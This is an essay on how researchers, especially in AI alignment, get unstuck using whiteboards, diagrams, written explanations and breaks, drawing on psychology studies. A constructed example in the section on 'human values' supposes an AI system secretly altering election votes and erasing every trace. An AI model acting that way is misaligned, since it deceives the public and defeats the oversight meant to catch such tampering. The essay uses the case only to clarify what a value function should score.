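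Explaining the problem to several such people may help. On the podcast Night Science, the biologist Harmit Malik describes telling the same puzzle to one person after another, a little differently each time. Eventually he notices that some part of the story never changes, and he looks there for the false assumption. In the shutdown example, that part would probably have been the button, which the person explaining the problem would have mentioned every time without asking whether it worked.

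## Working at a whiteboard

By the end of the conversation about the shutdown button, two people were keeping track of two agents, four situations and a scoring rule that nobody had written yet. A grid on a whiteboard would have made this easier. One person could have pointed to the cell for "indifferent agent, loose wire" and asked what goes there, and both would have known which case they were discussing.

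### What a board adds

On a whiteboard, position can show how things are related, whereas prose puts everything in a single order. If a researcher writes the agents across the top and the situations down the side, a forgotten case shows up as an empty cell. Unlike speech, a board also keeps earlier steps in view while people work on later ones. One mathematician quoted in Times Higher Education's *Tall blackboards and best chalk ‘still vital for mathematicians’* says this gives a lecture audience "an expanded short-term memory".

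Two people can also work on the same sketch or calculation. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Amie Wilkinson's chalkboard*, a mathematician describes sketching a problem in 40,000 dimensions for a collaborator, who may jump up during the explanation and correct the calculations. Mistakes are also easy to fix. A theorist quoted in Nautilus' *The Magic of the Blackboard* says the point of chalk is that it's easy to rub out.

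Not everyone needs a board to think. Dusa McDuff, another mathematician in the Times Higher Education article, usually works out her geometric problems in her mind or on paper, though she considers the blackboard essential to her teaching. In *Chalk*, Barany and MacKenzie (2011) studied mathematicians at a British university and found that, outside the seminar room, boards played a fairly limited part in most of their daily work. The mathematicians did much of that work on scrap paper, which they annotated and reworked much as they did the boards.

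### When a diagram beats a sentence

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, point out that a description and a diagram can contain the same information, so that you could reconstruct either from the other, and still differ greatly in how easy they are to use. They illustrate this with a problem about two weights hanging from ropes that run over and under three pulleys, in which the solver has to find the ratio of the weights when the system balances.

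If the first weight is 1, the tension in its rope is 1, and seven short steps show that the second weight is 5. But in a list of sentences, the facts needed for one step may be far apart. To add up the forces on the second weight, the solver has to find two ropes mentioned in different places, then check the whole list for a third. Larkin and Simon counted 138 checks of list items over the seven steps. In the diagram, everything needed for each step is at the current location or next to it, so the solver has almost nothing to search.

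Drawing can also reveal facts that nobody stated. Someone who draws a line across two parallel lines can see eight angles that were not in the written description. Larkin and Simon found that in a geometry proof, working out such facts from sentences took most of the work, while a person looking at the diagram sees them with almost no effort.

Larkin and Simon's counts come from a model of problem solving with a simple rule for where to look next. They explain well how a diagram could help, but they didn't time any people, so their work doesn't show how much it does help. Scaife and Rogers, in *External Cognition*, later quoted a complaint that nobody had a clear idea of the mental processes by which pictures help people understand a text, and thought the complaint applied to graphics in general.

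Alignment problems rarely involve physical objects, but diagrams can have the same advantages for abstract things. In a supply and demand graph, for example, the reader can find the equilibrium price where the curves cross. Larkin and Simon warn that a diagram helps only if it groups together the information people use together, and only if the reader knows how to draw conclusions from it. A researcher who keeps looking back and forth between two corners of the board should probably redraw the diagram to put that information side by side.

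### Asking what goes into "human values"

MIRI's field guide says a group can use a whiteboard to keep a public list of questions, missing concepts and promising ideas. In one format it suggests, people add to the list, split up to talk for 45 minutes about whatever excites them, then come back and add what they found.

The receiver also writes notes on the board for the transmitter to correct. MIRI wants these notes to be as formal as possible. They could be diagrams or statements in logic, but MIRI particularly recommends data types. A type specifies what kind of thing goes into a step and what kind comes out. For example, "length of a word" has the type words → numbers, because it takes a word, such as "banana", and gives a number, 6.

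In this constructed example, the transmitter says, "An AI system should learn human values from people's choices and then act on them." The receiver calls the values V and writes:

> V : ______ → score

The sentence sounded complete, but the transmitter now has to decide what V scores. They suggest outcomes, meaning the state the world ends up in.

The receiver tests this with two stories that end in exactly the same state, with Ana as mayor and everyone believing she won fairly. In one story she did, and in the other an AI system altered the votes and removed every trace. If V takes only outcomes, it must give both stories the same score, because a function can't give two answers for one input. The transmitter thinks the rigged election is worse. They realize they had been assuming that it doesn't matter how an outcome comes about, so they cross out "outcomes" and write "histories".

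This change rules nothing out, since V could still depend only on the last moment of each history. But there is far more to learn. If the world has three possible states, there are three outcomes to score, compared with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories over ten steps.

The transmitter then wonders whether the input should be a person's choices, since those are what the system can observe. The receiver thinks that choices belong to a different step, the one in which the system works out V, and draws it separately:

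> choices + ______ → V
>
> V : histories → score

The blank beside the first arrow is for anything else the system needs. The transmitter is about to cross it out when the receiver describes a woman who takes the 8:10 bus to work every day, although the 8:15 train would get her there sooner. She may like the bus, or she may not know about the train. She makes the same choices in both cases despite having different values. The system should book the bus if she likes it, and tell her about the train if she doesn't know about it.

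So choices alone can't determine V, and the transmitter writes "beliefs" in the blank. The plan to "learn human values from people's choices" assumed that people know what their options are. The system can't observe beliefs directly either, which leaves the narrower question of what evidence, besides choices, would let it tell a preference from a mistake.

Checking types catches only certain errors. Everything on this board could have consistent types even if people don't have stable scores for histories, which is one way formalising too early can mislead.

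### Watching mathematicians at the board

In *The Materiality of Mathematics*, Greiffenhagen analyses a video of a graduate logic lecture in which one proof takes almost forty minutes. The lecturer wrote his starting assumption at the top of the left board, then wrote the conclusion at the bottom before filling in the steps between them. A result from the previous lecture was already on the far right, ready to use. The students could now see the gap that the proof had to fill.

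The lecturer in the video kept the main steps on the left board and used the middle one for side proofs, which he erased without comment as soon as he finished them. When the left board filled up, he kept the starting assumption and erased a step he no longer needed. A stuck researcher could adapt this layout by writing what they are sure of at the top and what they want to show at the bottom, then looking for the first step they can't fill in between. But the lecturer already knew the proof, so the video is evidence about how to present an argument rather than how to find one.

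One board that Barany and MacKenzie describe is closer to research. A mathematician was trying to understand a complicated expression in a published paper. He wrote "To show" at the top of his office board and copied out the paper's reasoning in shorthand. He surrounded it with the questions he would have to answer for the reasoning to be valid, and techniques that might answer them. He replaced part of the general argument with a more specific case. He told Barany and MacKenzie that he could understand the expression, and hope to use it, only in this form.

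Two studies of the same videos examined what happens at the board just before an insight. The videos show six mathematicians, all finishing their PhDs, working alone for up to an hour on problems from a difficult undergraduate competition. In *Mathematical insights as novel connections*, Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues (2022) noted each time someone said something like "aha!". In the minute before, only 3.5% of the mathematicians' interactions with the board created a new equation or drawing, compared with 7.4% at times well away from an insight. In that minute, they mostly moved between things they had already written, and in less familiar ways.

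*An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues, 2025) measured how predictable each move a mathematician made at a whiteboard was from the previous minute of activity. A move with probability P has a "surprisal" of −log₂ P, so a 50% chance scores 1 and a 25% chance scores 2. Average surprisal was 1.23 shortly before an insight and 1.07 at other times, and it began to rise more than two minutes before the insight. One mathematician usually looked from a line she had drawn to a list of numbers beside it. About thirty seconds before an insight, she looked from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board instead, a move with a probability of 11%.

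The average difference is small, equivalent to the probability of a typical move falling from about 48% to 43%. The study also can't show that the board caused the insights. Tabatabaeian and colleagues suggest that looking around the board may produce new ideas, but also that people may explore more once frustrated with an old one. Still, it takes very little effort for a stuck researcher to stop adding to the board and compare two parts they haven't yet considered together.

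### When the drawing is not enough

People at a board often explain with their hands what they haven't drawn. Barany and MacKenzie saw seminar speakers point to where an erased statement had been, or cover part of an expression with a hand to leave it out briefly. The audience could follow, but the gestures left no mark on the board. In the example about values, the transmitter might have waved from "choices" to "V" while saying "and it figures out what she knows". Both people might have nodded without noticing that nothing on the board represented what she knew.

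Arrows cause a different problem, because people use the same arrow to mean that one thing causes another, comes before it or implies it. Suppose somebody writes:

> safe → passes the test → we deploy it

In a whiteboard diagram that reads "safe → passes the test → deployed", the first arrow might mean that every safe system passes, and the second that deployment comes next. Someone who reads the first arrow only as "these go together" may conclude that a system that passes is safe. Suppose that 50 of 100 systems are safe and all 50 pass, along with 40 of the unsafe ones. Then only 50 of the 90 that pass are safe, about 56%, compared with 50% before the test. Writing "implies" or "then" on each arrow takes a few seconds and would probably prevent the mistake. Cheng, Lowe and Scaife, in *Diagrammatic Representations in Cognitive Science*, say that both children and adults often understand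 textbook diagrams made of arrows, lines and boxes only superficially, so a reader may not notice the ambiguity.

Easy erasing can also hide mistakes. Barany and MacKenzie observed that when a speaker went back and added a condition to a theorem, people could treat its absence as an omission rather than an error. This keeps a lecture moving, but someone who adds "if the hacks are independent" to an old claim about two cameras may forget that they ever believed the claim without it, and so miss what they have just learned. It is safer to cross a statement out than to erase it.

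By the next day, even the people who filled the board may not understand what is on it. One mathematician told Barany and MacKenzie that he keeps his notes until he no longer recognizes the calculations, and that he rarely looks back at them before then. This may not matter if the writing has already helped people think, but it does matter if they plan to continue the work another day. A photograph preserves the marks, but not the order in which people made them or what they said while pointing.

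### Writing up the board

Someone should write up the whiteboard as a page of prose, preferably the same day, while they still remember what the gestures meant. They have to replace each arrow with a verb and each gesture with a sentence, and order the steps so that someone who wasn't there could follow them.

Writing up a result often exposes mistakes. Every mathematician Barany and MacKenzie interviewed described conclusions that failed when they tried to formalise them, or that turned out to be wrong after they had drafted a paper, submitted it or even had it accepted. Most saw writing up as a way to verify a result as much as to present it. It doesn't catch everything, since some errors survived until after acceptance.

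In the constructed example, the transmitter might begin the write-up with "The system observes a woman's choices and beliefs and infers V, which represents human values." V looked fine on the board, but this sentence treats one commuter's values as everybody's. The two people had assumed there is only one V, and neither noticed because they had discussed only one person at a time.

Suppose Ana scores a new park at 10 and a car park at 0, while Ben scores the park at 4 and the car park at 6. Adding their scores puts the park ahead, 14 to 6. But if Ben's scores were 40 and 60, he would make the same choices, and the car park would be ahead, 60 to 50. So the system needs another step to combine people's values, and their choices aren't enough to put the scores on a common scale. The transmitter can add this to the list of questions on the board, with a blank for whatever would set the scale.

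## Why putting a confusion into words often clears it up, and when it does not

People who recommend writing or explaining usually give one of four reasons. Trying to explain something shows you where your understanding runs out. It also makes you draw conclusions you hadn't drawn before. Writing things down means you don't have to keep them all in your head. Starting again from the beginning gets you away from an approach that wasn't working. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to all four, though nearly all the participants were students or online volunteers. Some results suggest that putting a problem into words can make it harder to solve.

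### Finding out that you can't explain it

Most people think they know how a zipper works until somebody asks them to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil measured it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

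After the explanation, the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average rating from before the explanation would be higher than about 69% of the ratings from after it.

The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia notices at once. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. People seem to confuse the same things when they think about conceptual problems. For example, "The reporter tells people what the predictor knows" sounds like an explanation of part of ELK, but it only states the reporter's purpose. Anyone who tried to write down how training would produce such a reporter would soon face the problem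 of the human simulator.

The kind of explanation people write also matters. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a summary of experiments on political policies by Fernbach and colleagues. People who explained in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Neither happened when people listed reasons for their preference. A researcher who likes AI debate could therefore list ten reasons for liking it and learn nothing. They would probably find a gap much sooner by explaining how the judge gets from the debaters' statements to the right answer. Wentworth's rule of writing down why you believe something has the same weakness, unless the writer traces the belief back to a step-by-step case, like the lying witness in the invented debate draft.

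In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested whether explaining how a zipper works shows people a specific gap in their knowledge of zippers. They ran three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 online participants. People rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and rated all six again. In the last two experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining one of the six things. The table gives the average fall in ratings on the seven-point scale.

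| Experiment | The thing people explained | The five things they didn't explain | All six, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
| 2: devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural events and economic policy | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain a zipper, people also doubted that they understood how snow forms, so much of the effect looks like a general loss of confidence. Some of the fall occurs without any explaining, since people who copied text also lowered their ratings. Meyers and colleagues note that people often give higher ratings on subjective questions the first time than the second, even when nothing happens in between. The comparison between explaining and copying is imperfect, though. The explaining groups ended up smaller, probably because more people gave up on the harder task, and control groups in most earlier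 studies had shown no fall.

Explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding more than copying did, but those ratings don't measure whether anyone found the gap in it. A researcher who only feels less sure after writing a page has no next step yet, and needs to go back and find the sentence they couldn't finish.

One failed explanation doesn't cure overconfidence permanently, either. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that a second session can break the illusion again, and more than the first did. A researcher who explained their problem thoroughly may well be overconfident about it again a few months later.

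### Drawing new conclusions while explaining

A student who reads that the heart has two sides might explain to themselves that one side must serve the lungs, although the book hasn't mentioned it yet. Psychologists call this self-explanation. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) cites a study by Chi and colleagues as finding that students who produce more explanations tend to learn more. That could mean that good students explain more. Experiments in which the researcher decides who explains are more convincing. Meyers and colleagues cite several, including one by Chi and colleagues from 1994, as evidence that people often learn more by explaining material than by reading it twice.

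Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 results from 64 research reports. On average, students who received prompts to self-explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than students who didn't, which would put the average prompted student above about 71% of the others. The size of the benefit depended on what the prompt asked for. These averages come from a summary for teachers, Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023):

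| What the prompt asked students to do | Average effect | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualize the material | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain it | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify a step or answer to someone else | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justify a step or answer | 0.42 | 20 |
| Describe their own understanding | 0.19 (not statistically significant) | 3 |

The magazine The Psychologist gives a plausible reason for the result in the last row, which is that students who describe the state of their own understanding aren't connecting the ideas in the material. Three results are too few to rely on, but the difference is easy to see in a researcher's notes. The note "I'm confused about whether the predictor knows the diamond is gone" only describes the researcher's state of mind. The researcher could instead write "If the predictor knows the diamond is gone, something in its computation must have changed when the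 diamond left", which describes the problem and lets them ask what would have changed.

Self-explanation had an average effect of 0.79 when students were studying a text but 0.48 when they were solving problems, which is more like being stuck. These numbers come from different studies, so some other difference between the studies may account for the gap. In mathematics, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found small to moderate improvements in skills, concepts and the ability to handle new kinds of problem, at least when students were tested immediately afterwards. They were more cautious about whether self-explanation reliably helps in classrooms. In some experiments, prompting students to explain made no difference or even reduced learning.

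Williams and Lombrozo, whom Meyers and colleagues also cite, gave people items that belonged to categories defined by a subtle rule. Those who explained why an item might belong to its category were more likely to discover the rule than those who described the item carefully. This task is closer to research than explaining a textbook is, since a student usually doesn't have to discover the rule. But the experiment guaranteed that there was a rule to find. On an open problem, where a single rule may not exist, the same urge to look for one underlying reason could lead a researcher to group unrelated failures under one name.

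### What paper and an audience add

The experiments on explaining don't show that writing has any special advantage. Evidence on writing itself comes from studies of "writing to learn", in which pupils write about a subject as part of being taught it. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) drew on 56 experiments with pupils from grades 1 to 12 and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, enough to put the average pupil who wrote above about 62% of those who didn't.

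The benefit was much the same in every subject. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) reports effect sizes of 0.31 for science and social studies and 0.32 for mathematics. The effect was 0.42 for writing an argument, which is mostly what researchers write, and 0.34 for writing an informational text. That difference could easily be chance, because only seven results concern arguments and the plausible range for their effect runs from 0.17 to 0.67. Wexler, in *The Writing Effect*, also warns that the results of such studies "can go both ways".

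Writing for a reader might help more than writing for yourself, as aelerinya found at Inkhaven, but the self-explanation results offer little support for this. Students who had to justify something to another person gained 0.43, and those who only had to justify it gained 0.42, though these figures come from different studies. Several experimenters have found benefits when students explain material to a fictitious student, but those students are also recalling the material and explaining it to themselves. To isolate the effect of the audience, an experimenter has to include one group that only recalls the material and another that explains it with nobody in mind.

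The most obvious benefit of paper seems to be that it relieves working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. The experimental evidence is indirect. Across 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, people who thought aloud performed about as well as people who worked in silence (the correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03). If getting thoughts out of your head freed up room for better ones, the people who thought aloud should have done better. But this result doesn't count against paper, because speech, unlike writing, disappears as soon as someone has said it.

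Gaviria and Corredor tried the opposite approach, giving people more to hold in memory. They asked 255 students to rate how well they understood events in their country's history. Some of the students had to give their ratings quickly while remembering syllables and patterns of dots. This had no direct effect on how much the students overestimated their understanding. Those who did badly on the memory tasks did overestimate more, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

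Limited working memory therefore probably isn't the main reason people overestimate how well they understand a zipper, but it could still be the main reason two people lose track of two shutdown agents in four situations. Writing a problem down should help most when it has too many parts to keep in mind, and least when it is short but somebody has misunderstood it.

### When talking gets in the way

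Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face they had seen were worse at recognizing it afterwards, an effect they named verbal overshadowing. In *Skimming the surface*, Lane and Schooler (2004) argue that this happens because describing a face draws attention to features that are easy to name, such as the nose, and away from the relations between features, which are hard to name but help more with recognition.

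Putting reasons into words can also make judgments worse. Wilson and Schooler had people taste strawberry jams and rate them. The ratings of people who only tasted the jams agreed quite well with those of experts, but the ratings of people who first wrote down reasons for their preferences showed little agreement. A researcher choosing between two projects might likewise talk themselves into the one that is easier to defend, though this is a guess, since nobody has expert ratings of unsolved alignment problems to compare with.

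Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, asked whether words also interfere with solving puzzles. They used "insight problems", which most people can solve but tend to get stuck on until the answer suddenly comes to them. In one example, a man dies in a car accident with his son beside him. The son goes to the emergency room, where the doctor looks at him and gasps, "This child is my son!" The solution is that the doctor is the boy's mother.

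People who struggle with this puzzle assume, without noticing, that the doctor is a man. The experiments therefore cast some doubt on writing as a way to find hidden assumptions.

In the first two experiments, undergraduates had six minutes to work on each puzzle. After two minutes, the experimenters interrupted them for a minute and a half. Some were told to write down everything they could remember about how they had been trying to solve the puzzle, while others did a crossword. The second experiment added a group that worked without interruption.

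| During the interruption | Puzzles solved, experiment 1 (86 students) | Puzzles solved, experiment 2 (123 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about their approach | 35.6% | 37.3% |
| Did a crossword | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| No interruption | No such group | 51.2% |

The writers did worse even though they had spent an extra minute and a half thinking about the puzzle. A few wrote down the correct answer to one puzzle without recognizing it.

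In the third experiment, 41 students worked either silently or while saying whatever came into their heads. Those who thought aloud did worse on insight problems but not on equally difficult problems that people solve step by step. The fourth experiment, with 83 students, gave the same result when students had no hint. Those who talked had a success rate 35 percentage points lower than the silent students on the insight problems, and did almost as well on the others.

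Schooler and colleagues wondered whether the talkers were embarrassed to abandon an approach they had just announced. So they told some students that people often fall into one way of thinking on these puzzles, and advised them to try another approach if they felt stuck. The advice didn't help with insight problems, and it made the talkers worse at the step-by-step ones, perhaps because they started looking for a trick that wasn't there. A stuck researcher probably needs something more specific than advice to question their assumptions, such as a new case to work through.

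Talking through a problem may get in the way when the answer depends on an idea surfacing from memory, such as the thought that doctors can be women. People can describe what they already have in mind but not how a memory surfaces, so talking may keep their attention on the approach that isn't working.

These results call for caution because in the first two experiments, the writers were already behind before anyone interrupted them (15.3% against 21.7% solved in the first). Neither the gap before the interruption nor the gap after it was statistically significant by itself in that first experiment. Schooler and colleagues suggest that students who knew they would have to write were already putting their thoughts into words, but the writers may also have been slightly worse at puzzles. The writers also described their approach so far, rather than listing the facts given in the puzzle and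 the assumptions they had added. Someone who wrote "the doctor is a man" in such a list would have a good chance of noticing that this isn't in the story.

Later results are mixed. Schooler and Melcher (1995), in *The ineffability of insight*, again found that verbalizing harmed performance only on insight problems. Other experimenters didn't find the effect when they tested for it with puzzles known as the Lilies, the Socks and the Coins. In another experiment, people who thought aloud were behind the others until past the halfway point, but solved as many insight problems in the end. The experimenters also disrupted some participants' inner speech by having them repeat sounds or listen to irrelevant talk. Those participants did better than people who worked silently or thought aloud, which suggests that even silent self-talk can hinder problem solving.

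In the 94 studies of thinking aloud, saying whatever came to mind had no overall effect on performance. People told to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than silent controls, though they took longer. So explaining a task usually helps, and the harm, if it is real, seems to affect a particular kind of problem, where the solver has started from the wrong picture. It would make sense for a stuck researcher to explain the problem once or twice and then, if the explanation stays the same, be quiet for a while.

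### People who find the idea before the words

Some people say they hardly use words for their best thinking. Schooler and colleagues quote Einstein: "I very rarely think in words at all." He said a thought came first, and he might try to express it in words afterwards.

In the 1940s the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked good mathematicians how they solved hard problems. According to Karlsson's *When is it better to think without words?*, nearly all of them said they didn't use words, clear images or equations. They described vibrations in their hands, nonsense words in their ears, or blurry shapes. When Hadamard worked on infinite series for his thesis, he pictured a ribbon that grew thicker where a term might be important. He also saw something like equations, but too far away to read.

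Karlsson speculates that putting a thought into words may inhibit other parts of the brain that are working on it, though he says he isn't sure. This fits with a 1937 study in which Durkin asked people to think aloud while solving insight problems and noticed that they usually went quiet just before the answer came. The mathematicians Tabatabaeian and colleagues filmed at whiteboards also wrote less new material in the minute before an insight.

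This testimony has the same defect as testimony in favor of writing. Einstein and the mathematicians Hadamard described were successful people remembering ideas that had worked, and nobody counted the mental images that led nowhere. Their testimony also doesn't show that they could have done without words, since Hadamard still had to turn the ribbon he pictured into a proof that other mathematicians could check.

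Someone who thinks in pictures may do best to write soon after a picture has formed, because it can feel complete when it isn't, just as people can think they understand a zipper until they try to explain how it works. Suppose a researcher imagines an AI system's goals as a landscape and feels that training "pushes it downhill toward honesty". They may need an hour of silence to form that picture. Then they need to write down what height stands for and why honesty is at the bottom, and the second will probably be difficult.

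### Breaks and fresh starts

People often explain a problem after taking a break from it. For example, someone might write to a colleague in the evening, sleep, and talk the problem through the next day. If the answer comes during the conversation, it may be due to the break rather than the explaining. Psychologists use the term "incubation" for progress that follows setting a problem aside.

Schooler and colleagues describe Kaplan's 1989 review of 18 incubation studies. A break helped in 12 and had no effect in two, and the other four were hard to interpret. Kaplan also reported three new experiments in which breaks helped. In Schooler's second experiment, students who took a break to do a crossword solved no more problems than those who worked straight through, but the break lasted only a minute and a half, and studies that find a benefit have generally used longer ones.

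Herbert Simon suggested that incubation works because people forget their failed approaches faster than they forget the problem, so after a break they are more likely to think of something else. Explaining a problem from the beginning could work similarly, because a newcomer needs to hear what the problem is before hearing what the researcher has tried. A researcher who leaves out the attempts may see a different place to begin.

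This could also explain why writing did so little for Schooler's students. They had to write down their strategies and attempted solutions, so they rehearsed what a break would have helped them forget. Those experiments didn't test this idea, because nobody explained the puzzle from scratch to someone who hadn't seen it. Still, it suggests an easy precaution when explaining a problem to a colleague, which is to describe the problem and one example of it before mentioning any of your attempts.

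### How often is "often"?

Researchers who recommend writing have usually seen it work many times, but they tend to forget the times when it didn't, so their experience isn't good evidence of how often it helps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gets confused 100 times and spends an hour explaining each confusion, but explaining has no effect. Half of the confusions are easy and have a 50% chance of clearing up in any hour. The other half are hard and have a 2% chance. On average, 26 confusions will clear up during the hour spent explaining them, and 25 of those will be easy ones. If the researcher remembers every success but only one failure in five, they will recall 26 successes and about 15 failures, and will honestly report that explaining works more than 60% of the time.

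The order in which people try things also matters. Suppose this researcher always writes first, then talks to a colleague about whatever remains, then goes for a walk about whatever remains after that, with an hour for each. Since the easy confusions clear up first, the problems left over get harder:

| What the researcher tries | Confusions remaining | Share that clear up in that hour |
|---|---|---|
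| Writing | 100 | 26% |
| Talking to a colleague | 74 | 18% |
| Going for a walk | About 61 | 12% |

Writing looks more than twice as effective as walking, although neither does anything. Someone who always walked first would reach the opposite conclusion.

Many people do the reverse and ask for help only after days of effort. This creates another problem, because by then they have read the relevant papers, tried the obvious ideas and perhaps come close to the answer. If explaining the confusion on the fifth day clears it up, the previous four days of work may deserve some of the credit.

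People can also underestimate how much explaining helped them, as Dunbar's biologist did when he forgot his colleagues' part in his discovery. So personal accounts don't show even roughly how much explaining helps.

### Students with answers and researchers without them

A student who notices a gap while explaining a textbook can usually fill it by reading the next chapter, asking the teacher, or working it out from what the book has already said. Rozenblit and Keil gave their participants an expert's explanation to read. The benefit of 0.55 that Bisra and colleagues report was measured mostly on answers that somebody could mark as right or wrong. A researcher who can't explain what makes a quantity inside a network stand for a diamond has no expert to consult and no way to have an answer marked.

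Researchers can notice a gap in their own explanation without knowing the answer, because they only have to compare what they have written with what an explanation would need. So noticing gaps is much more likely to carry over from students to researchers than filling them is.

Expertise also doesn't seem to protect people from the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, though not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent arguments that scientists' understanding may be patchy in much the same way as everyone else's. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that science may suffer from the illusion too, though this argument extends experiments on ordinary people and doesn't rest on a test of scientists.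 Still, alignment researchers should probably be most suspicious of the ideas they use every day, such as "the model's goal".

Sometimes filling the gap will transfer as well. People who fail the doctor puzzle already know that some doctors are women. Similarly, someone who trusts two cameras probably already knows that one thief can hack both, so they may supply the missing premise as soon as they see that one is missing. But seeing the gap won't be enough to fill it if what's missing is a method that no one has invented.

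### A comparison that would separate the causes

To find out which of these causes matters, an experimenter would need to find researchers with real open problems and randomly assign what each one does next, because people left to choose may write when they feel close to an answer and go for a walk when they feel hopeless. One design would ask researchers to report when they get stuck, list the next steps they can think of, and then spend an hour on one of four activities.

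| Activity for the hour | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Writing an explanation of the problem for a newcomer | Articulation and another hour on the problem |
| Thinking about the problem without writing or talking | Another hour on the problem |
| Something unrelated, such as a walk | A break |
| Writing an explanation of a different problem | Practice in explaining and a break from the problem |

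Afterwards they would spend another hour on the problem however they liked, then list their next steps again. A colleague who doesn't know what they did would judge whether the new list contains a better step. The experimenters should ask again a month later, since a step that looked promising may have led nowhere.

If people who wrote about their own problem did better than those who thought about it silently, the extra hour couldn't be the reason. If a walk helped as much as writing, the simplest explanation would be that both gave people a break, though they could help in different ways. If explaining a different problem worked just as well, the benefit would have little to do with finding a gap in their own, a result similar to the one with zippers and snow.

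A further variation could test the memory explanation. Half of the writers would hand in their pages before returning to the problem, and half would keep them. If the pages help mainly by storing information, the writers who handed them in should lose most of the benefit.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 30% of stuck researchers find a better step after thinking silently and 45% do after writing, the experimenters would need about 160 episodes of being stuck for each activity to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 640 episodes across all four activities, or 32 each for twenty researchers. They would need somewhat more if the same person tends to get the same result every time.

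## When writing takes the place of progress

Until somebody runs that experiment, researchers have to judge whether their writing is helping. This can be hard, because unproductive writing may be just as absorbing as writing that clears something up. A researcher could finish a readable draft every week for two months and still have no better idea of what to try next.

### How a draft becomes a substitute

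When an open problem is going badly, it's tempting to work on a draft instead, because its word count goes up, while a day of thinking often leaves nothing to show for it. Some Inkhaven residents did this by publishing filler or easy posts, but they had a daily quota. Researchers without a quota may do the same, but that's only a guess.

Writing clear sentences may also mislead a writer into feeling that the problem is clear, but this is a conjecture. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate how well they understand things like zippers, but their participants did so before they had written anything. Eleftheriou and colleagues found overconfidence in people who had been reading a chatbot's explanations rather than writing their own.

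Readers may make this worse, because they can enjoy a post about agency without knowing whether it brought anyone closer to a definition. An author who picks topics by what people liked last time could drift toward subjects that are pleasant to read about. This is also conjecture, since the scores from the MIRI writing days show which posts people liked but not how the scores affected what anyone wrote next.

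Authors may start defending a view once they have published it. The puzzle experiments by Schooler and colleagues are weak evidence against the idea that people stick to an approach because they have announced it. But mentioning an approach to an experimenter is a much smaller commitment than publishing a post under your own name.

Finally, polishing a draft gives the writer a respectable reason to put off a test that the idea might fail. Someone can spend a day improving the introduction instead of working on the one case that worries them. The evidence for this is mostly that it sounds familiar. Researchers can check whether they are doing this by asking what they would do next if the draft were finished. If the answer is a calculation they have been avoiding, they should probably do the calculation.

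### How one page turned into weeks of reading

Karnofsky's *The Wicked Problem Experience* gives an unusually detailed account of a piece of writing going wrong, though he reconstructs it from memory. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld had chosen GiveWell's first top charity, and he wanted to add a page explaining what their recommendations did and didn't mean. He described the page to Hassenfeld, who told him to write it.

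He began by claiming that GiveWell had tried to identify the charity that saves the most lives per dollar. But they hadn't compared their candidates with cancer research, for example. He then tried to claim that the top charity had rigorous proof of its results, but remembered that all its reports were internal. So he tried the completely modest claim that they had emailed 107 organizations, heard back from 59, and chosen the one that impressed them most. This was accurate, but he couldn't see why anybody would want to read it.

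Up to this point the writing was useful, because each attempt exposed a claim he couldn't support. He had been able to explain the page to Hassenfeld only because they both accepted premises that outsiders wouldn't.

Then he decided to describe the top charities as having "verifiable, demonstrated" impact, and to check the websites of the 48 organizations that hadn't taken part. He got through six in an hour, so he expected to need eight hours. Then he started reading research on wells that one water charity had cited. After two weeks he had covered about a third of the list. He tried to finish in one more week and reached 60%. Looking back, he says he needed to sidestep the points he was trying to establish, and that a writer can lose weeks this way when rephrasing a sentence would have been enough.

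He was doing real research throughout, which probably made the detour harder to notice. In alignment, someone might write "no existing method can do this" and spend three weeks reading about existing methods. They could have written "I don't know of a method that does this" and gone back to the problem.

### Must progress leave something to point to?

Mark Xu wants researchers to be able to point to "units of progress" on a timescale of days and weeks, meaning concrete examples or algorithms that bring them closer to the goal. He tells them not to settle for feeling that they understand more if they can't ground that feeling in an example or algorithm. His warning about spending more than roughly three days on one step has the same purpose.

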